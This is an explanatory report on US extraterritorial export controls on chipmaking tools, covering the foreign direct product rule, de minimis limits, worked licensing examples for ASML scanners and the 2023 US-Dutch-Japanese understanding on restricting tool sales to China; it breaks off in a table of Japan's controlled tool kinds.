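# US extraterritorial export rules and pressure on allies to restrict chipmaking tools

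## Why a US ban on chipmaking tools leaks through allied suppliers

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the machines that make advanced computer chips, mainly to hold back China's military and its development of artificial intelligence. The restrictions bind American companies, which build only some of the machines. Most of the others come from the Netherlands and Japan, two allies with their own export rules. Where those rules are looser than the American ones, a Chinese factory that cannot buy from an American company can buy from a Dutch or Japanese one. Engineers from the Dutch and Japanese companies can also service the machines the factory already owns.

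Washington has tried to close this gap by pressing the two governments to adopt matching controls. It has also claimed, through the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), that American law covers certain items made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the American rules.

### What the machines do

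A chip is built up in patterned layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. To make each layer, a factory deposits a film on the wafer, coats it with light-sensitive photoresist, projects the circuit pattern onto the coating, develops the image, and etches away the material that the pattern leaves exposed. According to ASML's *Strategic report*, part of the Dutch company's annual report for 2025, turning a bare wafer into finished chips takes hundreds of steps and up to six months.

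A handful of companies build the machines for these steps, which official texts call semiconductor manufacturing equipment and this report calls chip tools. ASML leads in lithography, the printing step, well ahead of Japan's Nikon and Canon. The main suppliers of deposition and etching tools are Applied Materials and Lam Research, both from California, and Tokyo Electron, which also makes most of the machines that apply and develop photoresist. KLA, also from California, leads in inspection and measurement. Its tools detect defects and check that each layer lines up with the one beneath, so that a factory does not spend more weeks processing a spoiled wafer.

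Chipmaking requires every one of these steps, so a factory with every kind of machine except etchers cannot make chips. AI raises the demands further, because the processors that train and run large models need the smallest features anyone can print and far more memory than ordinary computers do. This is why export-control specialists speak of chokepoints, stages of a supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls them also controls the stages that depend on them.

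### EUV, immersion DUV and the service engineer

Lithography is the tightest of the chokepoints, and two generations of machine matter. The finest detail that a machine can print follows from a short formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

Here CD (critical dimension) is the smallest printable feature, λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) describes how well the optics gather and focus that light, and k₁ reflects the effect of processing techniques. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light and keep a thin layer of water between lens and wafer, which raises NA to about 1.35. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light, and the standard model has an NA of 0.33. Dividing wavelength by NA gives 143 nanometres for immersion DUV and 41 for EUV, so for the same k₁ an EUV machine prints features about three and a half times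 finer in a single exposure. ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines.

Immersion DUV can still print much of the same detail as EUV through multiple patterning. The factory prints one set of lines, processes the wafer, then prints a second set in the gaps, and sometimes a third. This takes more masks (the master images of the pattern) and more steps, and each additional exposure can misalign the layers, so fewer good chips come off each wafer. Each layer also needs more deposition and etching, so a Chinese factory without EUV relies more on the kind of machines Tokyo Electron makes, as well as on ASML's older DUV machines.

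Toolmakers continue to service and upgrade their machines after selling them. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in a newsletter on China and technology, describes ASML and Tokyo Electron staff who work full time inside customers' factories, doing preventive maintenance, recalibrating tools and swapping parts. For instance, the laser that supplies the light in a DUV machine wears out, and an engineer has to replace it, usually with one from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton of Japan. In July 2026 ASML (2026) told investors that much of its upgrade business now consists of software, which raises a machine's output at once with little downtime. With this care the machines last, and about 95 per cent of the systems ASML has sold over the past thirty years are still in use.

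It is uncertain how long the tools would last without their makers' support. ChinaTalk mentions experts who expect a cut-off to make them useless within a year, but doubts that estimate. Most of the field engineers are Chinese nationals whom ASML and Tokyo Electron hired locally, and a chip factory could hire them itself. Spare parts look like the harder problem, though Chinese makers and unauthorised vendors could supply some of them. As replacements for the foreign machines, Chinese etching and deposition tools are at or near the standard that advanced chips require, but Chinese lithography tools are not, according to the same analysis.

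### Each state licenses its own exporters

A company that wants to ship a controlled item applies to its own government, which looks at the item, the buyer and the likely use, and then grants or refuses a licence. BIS does this for Lam, the Dutch government for ASML, the Japanese government for Tokyo Electron. Even the European Union, which keeps a common list of controlled goods, leaves the licensing and the enforcement to its member states, as CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* points out. (CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is a think tank in Washington.)

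The Wassenaar Arrangement is meant to keep these national systems roughly consistent. Its member governments agree on shared lists of weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and each member writes the lists into its own law. The arrangement does not issue licences or punish anyone. It works by consensus, so a single government can keep a new type of machine off the list.

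The Netherlands, at least, can control items that Wassenaar does not, although CSIS argues that neither it nor Japan can. The Dutch government expanded its national controls in January 2025 to cover certain measurement and inspection systems, according to ASML's annual report. In November 2025 the EU added some of the Dutch controls, including those on immersion DUV, to its common list. But a government that acts alone cannot point to an international obligation, and it has to face Chinese retaliation and its own exporters by itself.

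### One factory, two sets of rules

Suppose a factory in China makes advanced processors using deposition machines from Applied Materials, etchers from Lam and Tokyo Electron, inspection tools from KLA and immersion DUV machines from ASML. If the United States bars American companies from dealing with the factory, Applied, Lam and KLA stop their deliveries and withdraw their engineers, but the engineers from ASML and Tokyo Electron keep working there. In practice, according to ChinaTalk, the three American companies may not service tools in China's advanced factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron may, even if they could no longer sell those tools there.

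Suppose the factory needs twenty more etchers to expand. Before the ban, it would have bought ten from Lam and ten from Tokyo Electron. If Japan's own controls don't cover the Tokyo Electron model, or if the Japanese government grants a licence, the factory still gets all twenty by buying them from Tokyo Electron, and Lam loses ten sales. The industry calls this kind of replacement sale "backfill".

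The chipmaker has lost some time, because its engineers tuned their process to Lam's etchers and have to tune it again for the replacements, which can take months. The Lam machines it already has will also run worse without Lam's parts. The ban has a large effect where allied companies sell no equivalent, which may well be true of some of KLA's inspection tools, and a small effect where a Dutch or Japanese competitor makes something nearly as good. American toolmakers lose sales in both cases, and where a competitor replaces them, the money that would have funded their next generation of machines funds the competitor's.

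ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly sell machines of their own design that contain some American technology, and they sell them openly and legally under their own countries' laws. The Vandenberg Coalition's *PRIMER* (2026), a briefing that argues for tighter controls, misdescribes the leak as allies buying American technology and reselling it to China. The briefing is more accurate about the equipment China already has, which includes hundreds of immersion DUV machines from the Netherlands that all need constant servicing.

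New machines have also continued to arrive in China. ASML may not ship EUV machines there, but it can ship immersion machines if it gets a Dutch licence. In October 2025, heise online's *Lithography systems* listed the NXT:1980Di, an immersion model, among the machines ASML could still sell there.

### What China is worth to ASML

How much an allied government loses by matching American rules depends on how much its companies earn in China. Published figures for China's share of ASML's sales range from a fifth to a third, largely because they measure different things.

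The 33 per cent reported for China's share of ASML's 2025 sales counts machines only. TrendForce, a market research firm, took the figure from ASML's results presentation, which gives it as China's share of net system sales. Caixin Global (2026) reported it as a share of total sales, which also include service and upgrades. ASML's *Financial performance* report gives 2025 sales of €24.5 billion for systems and €32.7 billion in total, so Chinese buyers took about €8.1 billion worth of machines, or about a quarter of total sales.

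CSIS puts China's share of ASML's revenue at 27 per cent for the same year. As a share of total sales, that fits the accounts if Chinese customers also bought between €0.5 billion and €1 billion of service and upgrades. One reason for caution is that China's share was also 27 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 alone, before it jumped to 42 per cent in the third (Taipei Times, 2025), and a single quarter is a poor guide to a full year. Another is that CSIS's figure for the United States, 16 per cent, is well above the roughly 12.5 per cent implied by ASML's tax report. The evidence probably doesn't support an estimate for China more exact than "a bit over a quarter".

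The 20 per cent figure is ASML's forecast of China's share of its total sales in 2026. ASML first gave it in January, when it expected sales of between €34 billion and €39 billion for the year, because China made up about that much of its order backlog. The company was still giving the same percentage in October, according to Zhang (2026), *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. By then, the AI boom had raised expected total sales to between €44 billion and €45 billion, according to a Chinese financial news report, 金融界's *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高，部分客户就2029至2030年设备采购表达意向* (2026).

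| Year | China's share | Share of what | In euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 36% | total sales | 10.2 billion |
| 2025 | 33% | machines only | about 8.1 billion |
| 2025 | about 27% | total sales | about 8.8 billion |
| 2026 (forecast) | about 20% | total sales | about 9 billion |

The 2024 row comes from *ASML Holding N.V. (ASML)* on the financial data site Stock Analysis. The last column shows that ASML's Chinese business is holding steady or growing slightly in 2026. China's percentage of sales falls because sales to everyone else are growing much faster. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in July that the extra Chinese demand came mainly from companies making logic chips (such as processors, as opposed to memory) for the domestic market.

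ChinaTalk says allied companies earn as much as 25 per cent of their income from servicing tools in China. That cannot be ASML's share of sales, because service and upgrades for all its customers worldwide came to 25 per cent of sales in 2025. If the 27 per cent figure is sound, the same arithmetic puts service and upgrades in China at roughly 2 or 3 per cent of ASML's sales. Ending this service would then cost ASML little in fees but put at risk machines in China worth many times as much. ASML would lose more from later machine sales, because few customers will order a machine that its maker may not repair.

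### Persuade, pay or compel

A US administration can try to close the gap in three ways. It can try to persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments to write matching rules, by sharing intelligence and arguing that Chinese chips threaten them too. It can offer subsidies, tariff relief or access to American contracts to make up for the business that ASML and Tokyo Electron would lose. ASML's compensation could not exceed its sales in China, about €9 billion a year, and should be a good deal less because much of that trade is in machines for mainstream chips. Finally, it can force the companies to comply by applying the FDPR to them directly. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2026, would do this if their governments missed a deadline.

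There is also a case for US restraint. Each new restriction gives Chinese factories another reason to buy Chinese tools, and threatening Dutch and Japanese toolmakers gives them a reason to stop using American parts. If these reactions are strong enough, the pressure could leave Washington with less control than it started with.

Which of these options is wisest depends partly on facts still in dispute: whether controls adopted under pressure last once the pressure eases, how much existing controls have slowed Chinese chipmaking, and whether chip tools are so unusual that nothing learned from them applies to other chokepoints. It also depends on law, because compulsion is an option only if a US agency can claim authority over a machine that a Dutch company assembled in Veldhoven and sold to a buyer in Shanghai.

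## How US law claims authority over a machine made abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) bases its authority on the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which it writes under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An exporter must determine whether a machine is "subject to the EAR", which means BIS has jurisdiction over it, and whether the particular sale needs a licence. Many goods are subject to the EAR but need no licence, according to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the part of the regulations that defines jurisdiction. For example, since early 2025 BIS has claimed jurisdiction over practically every immersion DUV machine bound for an advanced Chinese chip factory, yet ASML needs no US licence to ship one from the Netherlands.

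American-origin goods stay subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) wherever they go. A foreign-made machine becomes subject to them if it contains enough controlled American content, is the direct product of American technology or software, or was made in a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product.

### American parts inside the machine

The de minimis rule is a matter of arithmetic. The exporter adds up the value of the controlled American parts in the machine, and of any American software that comes with it, and divides by the value of the whole:

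share = value of controlled US content / value of the machine

A machine bound for China or most other countries is subject to the EAR if controlled American parts make up more than 25 per cent of its value. For a handful of states, such as Iran and North Korea, the limit is 10 per cent. A part counts as controlled only if it would need a US licence to go to the same destination by itself, so ordinary screws and cables are excluded. Under these limits, BIS would have jurisdiction over a $60 million scanner with $9 million worth of controlled American parts, a share of 15 per cent, if it were shipped to Iran but not if it were shipped to China.

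A manufacturer can stay under the 25 per cent limit by replacing a few American parts. For certain goods, BIS has therefore cut the limit to zero, so that any controlled American content brings them under US export rules. In October 2023 it did this for a class of immersion DUV machines that includes ASML's NXT:1980Di, when the buyer would use them to make advanced logic chips. The zero limit does not apply if the country that first exports the machine has put machines of that type on its own control list. According to a footnote in the EAR, Japan did so in July 2023 and the Netherlands on 9 September 2024. From that day, the 25 per cent limit applied again to these ASML machines, and the Dutch government decided whether they could be exported.

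### American technology behind the machine

The FDPR can apply to a machine that contains no American parts. A direct product is the immediate result of using technology or software, and "technology" here means designs, process recipes and other know-how. If a Korean company builds an etcher from blueprints it licensed in California, the etcher is a direct product of American technology.

A foreign-made item can also be subject to the EAR because of the equipment that produced it. The plant meets this condition if one "major component" is a direct product of American technology. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to producing the item, including testing equipment. A Taiwanese chip factory that cannot run its line without a KLA inspection tool meets the condition, and so does one that depends on a tool built in Singapore to American designs.

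Without further limits, this test would give BIS jurisdiction over a large part of the world's electronics. Each version of the FDPR therefore applies only to listed items intended for a specified destination, buyer or use. The exporter must also know, or have reason to know, that the item is intended for that destination, buyer or use. In April 2026 the regulations contained thirteen versions, and the table shows the eight that matter most here.

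| Version | Foreign-made items | Destination, buyer or use |
|---|---|---|
| National security (the oldest) | Items that the US controls for national security reasons | China, Russia and other states of concern |
| Footnote 1 (2020) | Anything made with listed US technology or equipment | Huawei and its affiliates |
| Russia and Belarus (2022) | Everything on the US control list, plus further goods | Russia, Belarus, occupied Crimea |
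| Footnote 4 (2022) | Anything made with listed US technology or equipment | Named organisations, mostly in advanced computing |
| Supercomputer (2022) | Anything made with listed US technology or equipment | Supercomputers in China |
| Advanced computing (2022) | AI chips and computers that contain them | China at first, later many more countries |
| Chip tools (2024) | The most advanced chip tools | China and other countries under a US arms embargo |
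| Footnote 5 (2024) | Most other chip tools | Named Chinese chipmakers; since 2025, any advanced logic or DRAM factory in China |

The Entity List is the US list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. BIS adds a footnote to an organisation's entry when it wants a special version of the FDPR to apply to that organisation. DRAM is the main working memory of computers.

### From 1959 to the Huawei rules

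The Commerce Department first claimed control over the direct products of American technical data in 1959, and the claim stayed narrow for six decades. The national security version of the rule still has roughly the same limits. It applies only if the foreign product is itself sensitive enough to be on the control list, the American technology behind it is of a kind that the US government releases only with a written assurance, and the buyer is in a country of concern.

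BIS put the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, which cut it off from American suppliers, but factories in Taiwan kept making its chips with American equipment. In May 2020 BIS extended the FDPR to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's own designs. Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies, so in August 2020 BIS dropped the design condition and extended the rule to anything made with the listed technology or equipment, as long as Huawei was a party to the deal. The current licence requirement dates from that August rule, according to BIS's question-and-answer page *Foreign Direct Product Rules*.

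Under the Huawei rules, an ordinary product could fall under American law because of who was buying it. *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*, a guide from the training company Learn Export Compliance, describes the later footnotes as the same approach applied to new targets. On 3 February 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) gathered the versions of the rule into a single section of the regulations. Three weeks later, less than a day after Russian troops crossed into Ukraine, it announced two more versions for Russia and Belarus.

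*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule of 7 October 2022 that opened the current campaign against Chinese chipmaking, added the advanced computing and supercomputer versions of the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) and extended the Entity List version to more organisations. For chip tools, it relied on conventional list controls, which cover exports from the United States and American-made machines abroad. A year later, BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) lengthened the list of tools and applied it to every country under a US arms embargo, but it did not include an FDPR for tools either. So for two years BIS claimed jurisdiction over an AI chip made in Taiwan but, apart from the zero limit for certain immersion machines, made no comparable claim over the Dutch and Japanese tools that could make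 such a chip in China.

### Limits on what Americans may do

The October 2022 rule also restricts people directly. "US persons" need a licence to support the production of advanced chips in China. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, anyone in the United States, and American companies, including their foreign branches. Support includes shipping and servicing machines that are not subject to the EAR, so an American engineer needs a licence even to service a Japanese etcher used for that production.

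This is partly why Applied, Lam and KLA withdrew their staff from advanced Chinese factories while ASML and Tokyo Electron did not. In October 2023 BIS exempted Americans who work for companies from allied countries, so an American employed by ASML can continue this work. ASML's Dutch and Chinese engineers were never US persons.

The FDPR does not fill this gap. Both of its versions for chip tools cover "commodities", which means machines and the parts designed for them, but not an engineer's labour or software written abroad. The one exception comes from general enforcement law, under which a company may not knowingly service a machine that reached its user in violation of the EAR. BIS tells companies to check a machine's licence history before they agree to repair it.

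### The December 2024 rule and the chip inside the machine

BIS closed part of the gap for new machines on 2 December 2024. In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), it wrote that it had found Chinese companies of concern still buying foreign-made tools that depended on American technology. The rule created two versions of the FDPR. The chip-tool version is a countrywide control on the most advanced tools, including EUV and the more accurate immersion DUV machines. The footnote 5 version covers a much longer list of tools, including older immersion machines, but only for certain factories. BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List on the same day and changed the entries of 14 others, according to *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. Sixteen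 of the listed organisations received footnote 5.

One change to the plant test made the two versions so broad. Earlier versions covered an item if a plant with American equipment had produced it. The new ones also cover an item that merely contains something such a plant produced. A note in the regulations gives the integrated circuit, an ordinary chip, as the example.

For example, a chip factory in Taiwan makes a controller chip using a deposition machine that Applied Materials designed in California. ASML's supplier solders the chip onto a circuit board, and ASML installs the board in a scanner. If the scanner is of a listed type and bound for a covered Chinese factory, it is subject to the EAR, because it contains a chip from a factory that depends on a machine that is a direct product of American technology. This applies even though the chip may be worth a dollar and the scanner $60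 million. The scanner could still be subject to the EAR if the Taiwanese factory had no American production tools, because under the note the making of a chip includes its packaging and testing, so an American tester at the end of the line is sufficient.

In theory an exporter can show that none of the chips in its machine has such a history. BIS has made this very hard by adding a warning, Red Flag 26, to its guidance for exporters. Under the warning, an exporter whose listed tool contains even one chip must assume that the rule applies until it has established otherwise. BIS based the warning on its own assessment of supply-chain data. The presumption looks safe, since almost every chip factory uses American tools. To rebut it, a toolmaker would have to trace every chip in its machine to a factory and then audit the factory.

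The wording left a gap because it refers to plants outside the United States. A scanner that would have been subject to the EAR with a Taiwanese chip might not have been with a chip made in Texas. BIS dealt with this by setting the de minimis limit to zero for listed tools that contain an American-made chip and are going to the same destinations or buyers. A toolmaker therefore gains nothing by replacing American chips with foreign ones, or the reverse.

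Two other parts of the rule concern allied companies. BIS applied the advanced-computing version of the FDPR to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that AI processors need, and set a threshold of 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which every stack then in production exceeded. It also tightened the licence requirement for American components that go into chip tools built in China. A temporary licence exempts American and allied toolmakers that have less sensitive parts made by Chinese subcontractors, and under the December 2024 rule it expires on 31 December 2026.

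Six weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) amended its own rule. Most importantly, the footnote 5 version now applies to any factory in China that makes advanced logic or DRAM chips, whether or not BIS has listed it. Advanced logic means chips of the 16/14-nanometre generation or newer. The December rule had defined advanced DRAM by a memory-cell area below 0.0019 square micrometres, a figure from an industry roadmap. BIS found that real factories did not match the roadmap and that the rule missed some of the memory it was meant to cover, so it raised the figure to 0.0026. It also added items that improve the resolution or accuracy of immersion DUV machines, and confirmed that it can tell a company directly that the FDPR applies to a given product.

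### The 33 excluded countries

BIS claimed this jurisdiction but waived most of the licence requirements for exports from 33 countries: Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and every member of the European Union except Cyprus and Malta. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are not on the list. South Korea and Israel have their own toolmakers, and foreign toolmakers have factories in Singapore and Malaysia.

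BIS said it excluded these countries because they belong to multilateral export control regimes, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, and have the legal authority to control the important tools themselves. That cannot be the whole explanation, because South Korea also belongs to Wassenaar but was not excluded. The US has also used the exclusion to bargain with the Netherlands and Japan.

For the most advanced tools, an exporter in a listed country needs no US licence, even if that country's government approves sales that Washington would refuse. The only condition is that the exporter has no Chinese parent. An exporter in any other country is exempt only if that country has "equivalent" controls, meaning it has put the tool on its own control list and applies the same policy as BIS to licence applications. South Korea, for example, would fail this test if it listed every tool but granted licences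 more freely than BIS.

Under the footnote 5 version, whether a sale needs a US licence depends on where the machine ships from, where the exporter has its headquarters and what kind of tool it is. BIS placed older immersion machines and some other capable tools in a new category, 3B993, which it treats more strictly than the rest. The table shows which sales to footnote 5 factories need a licence.

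| Machine leaves from | Exporter's headquarters | Tools in category 3B993 | Other covered tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 33 countries | Anywhere but China | No | No |
| South Korea | Anywhere but China | Yes, unless South Korea has an equivalent control | No |
| Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel | One of the 33 countries | Yes | No |
| Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel | Any other country, including the United States | Yes | Yes |
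| Any country | China | Yes | Yes |

The fourth row covers American companies. The United States is not one of the 33 countries, so an American toolmaker that builds machines in Malaysia or Singapore needs a licence for all of them. A Dutch competitor with a factory in the same country needs one only for category 3B993 and the most advanced tools. American companies had complained that Dutch and Japanese rivals were taking the sales they lost to export controls. The rule was meant to reduce that disadvantage, but in this case the disadvantage remains.

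The list of countries does not appear to have changed. In May 2026, CustomsMobile's online copy of the regulations, *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024), still cited only the December 2024 rule. The latest large amendment is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November. The four changes in BIS's summary concern data centres that serve Chinese customers, AI chip exports to five more countries, checks on chip designers, and the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule, an unenforced set of worldwide controls from January 2025. None concerns chip tools, but the rule also amends the parts of the EAR that contain the tool controls, so it may have made smaller changes there.

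In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions, including the footnotes, to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. BIS suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Unless BIS has extended the suspension, a listed chipmaker can no longer avoid the restrictions by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. The rule makes little difference to how footnote 5 affects advanced logic and DRAM factories, because the footnote 5 restrictions apply to them with or without it.

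BIS could remove a country from the 33 quickly, because the Export Control Reform Act lets it issue such rules without advance notice, public comment or a vote in Congress.

### One scanner, two routes

Suppose ASML builds an NXT:1980Di in Veldhoven, with a light source that its subsidiary Cymer made in San Diego. The scanner sells for $60 million and contains $9 million of controlled American parts. The buyer is a factory in Shanghai that makes advanced logic chips and is on the Entity List with a footnote 5 designation.

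ASML first considers shipping the scanner from the Netherlands. The scanner's American content is 15 per cent, below the ordinary limit of 25 per cent. The zero limit of October 2023 does not apply, because the Netherlands controls this type of machine. If the light source contains an American-made chip, however, the zero limit of December 2024 applies and the scanner is subject to the EAR.

Suppose Cymer has used only Taiwanese chips. ASML then has to check the scanner against the FDPR. The scanner is probably not a direct product of American technology, since ASML designed it in Veldhoven. Finding out whether the Veldhoven plant depends on an essential machine of American design would take some investigation, but the answer hardly matters, because the scanner is full of chips and Red Flag 26 applies. The scanner is on the list of covered tools and the buyer has a footnote 5 designation,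 so BIS again has jurisdiction.

ASML needs no US licence, because the scanner leaves from an excluded country and its exporter is Dutch, so the first row of the table applies. The restriction on US persons does not stop the sale either, because ASML's American employees are exempt. ASML does need a Dutch licence, so the Dutch government decides whether the factory gets its scanner.

Suppose an ASML subsidiary ships the same scanner from a warehouse in Singapore. The scanner would have needed a Dutch licence to get there, because the Dutch control covers all destinations. The jurisdiction tests give the same results as before. The October 2023 limit still doesn't apply, because it depends on the country that first exported the machine, which is still the Netherlands. But the third row of the table now applies to the machine, which is in category 3B993, so the subsidiary needs a licence from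 BIS. Shipping from South Korea would require one only if South Korea had no equivalent control.

A newer and more accurate immersion scanner would fall under the chip-tool version of the rule, which applies to every buyer in China, listed or not. The scanner would be exempt if exported from the Netherlands, but would need a US licence if exported from Singapore, unless Singapore had equivalent controls.

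A spare part can need a US licence even when the scanner itself did not. If a scanner sold from the Netherlands needs a new light source, a replacement from San Diego is an American product, even when ASML ships it on from Veldhoven. Entity List entries normally require a licence for anything subject to the EAR, so ASML would need BIS's permission to repair a machine that it was free to sell under US law. If it could instead fit a light source from Gigaphoton, shipped by Gigaphoton from Japan, the exclusion would apply and no US licence would be necessary.

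### Penalties, and what BIS can see

A company that breaks the rules faces a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum of a few hundred thousand dollars, whichever is higher. For the scanner from Singapore, the maximum would be $120 million. Wilful violations are crimes, punishable by fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

The best-known penalty under the FDPR was against Seagate, an American maker of hard disk drives. In April 2023 BIS fined the company $300 million for selling Huawei more than seven million drives, worth about $1.1 billion, without a licence after the August 2020 rule. Seagate had assumed that only the last stage of manufacture counted, whereas BIS looked for American equipment at every stage. BIS said the fine was more than twice the profit on the sales. Seagate's two competitors, Western Digital and Toshiba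 of Japan, had stopped supplying Huawei without being penalised, which suggests that the threat of a penalty can be enough to change a foreign company's behaviour. The case is weaker evidence that BIS could collect such a sum abroad, because Seagate runs its business from California.

A denial order, which bars a company from dealing in anything subject to the EAR, is the stronger penalty against a company like ASML. ASML could no longer obtain light sources from San Diego, and without them it could not finish most of its scanners for anyone. That would hurt Intel and the other chipmakers that Washington wants to support, so BIS could hardly impose the order in full. It could deny individual parts or licences instead. For now, scanners shipped from Veldhoven need no US licence, so the question is hypothetical for them.

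Violations are also hard to detect because a machine shipped from Veldhoven to Shanghai never passes through US customs. The Export Control Reform Act authorises BIS to investigate abroad, demand information and inspect goods before and after shipment, but under BIS regulations its officials are to act with due care and, as far as possible, in line with the host country's laws. In China, they cannot enter a factory without the government's cooperation.

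BIS therefore leaves much of the investigation to exporters, who have to look into the warning signs in its guidance before they ship. The December 2024 rule added eight warning signs, including an order for advanced equipment from a factory that supposedly makes only older chips, a new customer whose senior engineers used to work for a listed company, and a bridge or other physical connection between an ordinary factory and an advanced one. BIS treats two buildings connected in this way as one. BIS can let a listed factory buy older equipment under a special exception, for which only one factory qualified at first. The exporter then has to notify BIS 45 days before shipment, report the installation within 30 days and confirm every year that the factory is not making advanced chips.

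These methods work best with companies that keep good records and have something to lose in the United States, and less well with small third-country parts dealers that have no American business. In the November 2026 rule on AI chips, BIS also warned governments that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the US export control system. The most useful evidence on Dutch and Japanese chip tools is in the two countries' licence files and customs records, which BIS sees only if those governments choose to share them.

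## How the Netherlands and Japan came to restrict tool sales

In 2018 the United States had almost none of these powers over foreign-made chip tools. To stop the sale of a Dutch machine, it had to persuade the Dutch government. That year the Dutch government had licensed ASML to sell a $150 million EUV scanner to a customer in China, reportedly Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading chipmaker.

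The US Commerce Department first looked for a way to block the sale directly, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*. It audited the scanner and found that American parts made up less than 25 per cent of its value, too little for the US to control the sale under the de minimis rule. American officials then held at least four rounds of talks with the Dutch. In June 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to stop the sale, and when Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, he received an intelligence report on what might follow if China acquired the technology. Reuters describes American officials using intelligence and argument to persuade the Dutch, without threatening penalties.

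ASML's licence had expired unused on 30 June. The Dutch foreign ministry's public database showed no new licence in the following eight weeks, the usual period for a renewal. The Dutch government could withhold a licence without passing a new law, because EUV machines were on the Wassenaar list and already required one. It did not restrict ASML's other sales, and the company expected older machines to increase its Chinese sales in 2020.

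### Washington goes first

The Biden administration consulted its allies about the October 2022 controls and then introduced them alone. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* gives two reasons. Chinese chipmakers were buying tools as fast as they could because they expected a ban, and Washington wanted to show that it was not asking allies to bear costs it would not bear itself.

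This was a gamble. Dutch and Japanese companies had stayed out of some markets that American companies dominated, because developing a competing product could cost billions of dollars and win few customers. That investment might become profitable once American companies had to leave the advanced part of the Chinese market. CSIS estimated that China would need decades to replace the American tools alone, but as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. It shows no calculation for either figure, but it is right that such help would shorten the time.

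The American rules had two parts. The first was a countrywide control on 11 kinds of tool that only advanced factories use. BIS would normally refuse a licence if the buyer was a Chinese company, and would decide case by case if the factory in China belonged to a company from a trusted country. The second part covered all other tools, but only for factories making logic chips of the 16-nanometre generation or newer, DRAM of 18 nanometres or less, or NAND storage memory with at least 128 layers. SMIC's 14-nanometre factories therefore needed a licence that BIS would normally refuse to buy any American tool, while its 28-nanometre factories could still buy all but the 11 kinds without one.

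Washington wanted the Dutch and Japanese governments to commit that their companies would not take over the sales that American companies had lost. It also wanted them to withhold advanced lithography machines, which American companies do not make.

### The understanding of January 2023

Rutte discussed the matter with President Biden at the White House in January 2023 (Space War). On 27 January negotiators from the three countries concluded their talks in Washington. Bloomberg's *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (2023) reported that the Netherlands would stop ASML from selling at least some immersion DUV machines to China and that Japan would set similar limits for Nikon. A source confirmed the deal to the Associated Press three days later (Durbin and Madhani, *Biden's huge computer chips campaign against China has won over the Dutch*, 2023).

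The governments published no text and planned no announcement. Rutte told reporters that if the talks produced anything, "it is questionable if this will be made very visible". Japanese government spokesman Seiji Kihara promised only "appropriate steps" in light of other countries' regulations, according to Reuters' *Japan, Netherlands to join U.S. in restricting chip equipment exports to China* (2023). Some officials preferred to call the result an "understanding" because they had not yet settled the details.

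The deal's known contents come from unnamed officials and from the rules that the two governments later wrote. People with knowledge of the deal told CSIS that it included both American requests, on lithography and on backfilling. CSIS inferred that the lithography part also covered electron-beam tools, which write the masks, and the machines that apply and develop photoresist. Japan's 2023 rules turned out to be narrower than CSIS had inferred.

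Washington kept the talks secret, which both allies wanted because they feared Chinese retaliation. In December 2022 it had also put Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's leading lithography company, on the Entity List. The listing made it harder for SMEE to buy foreign components, so SMEE was less likely to soon take the business that ASML and Nikon were about to give up. CSIS thought this probably helped persuade the two governments. There is no report that Washington paid for the agreement.

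### Japan's 23 kinds of tool

Japan was the first to write the understanding into law. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) opened a draft for public comment from 31 March to 29 April 2023, according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune. It issued the final rules on 23 May, and they took effect on 23 July. *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, a CSIS translation of the documents, notes that the rules apply to every destination, although most press coverage described them as aimed at China.

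The rules cover 23 kinds of tool. The counts below come from *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* (2024), an entry in the International Energy Agency's policy database. The descriptions come from *Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls Explained* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide by a company that sells export-control software.

| Step | Kinds | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition | 11 | Atomic-layer deposition; selective tungsten and molybdenum deposition |
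| Lithography | 4 | Immersion DUV machines; photoresist machines designed for EUV |
| Etching | 3 | Etchers for three-dimensional structures and for deep, narrow holes |
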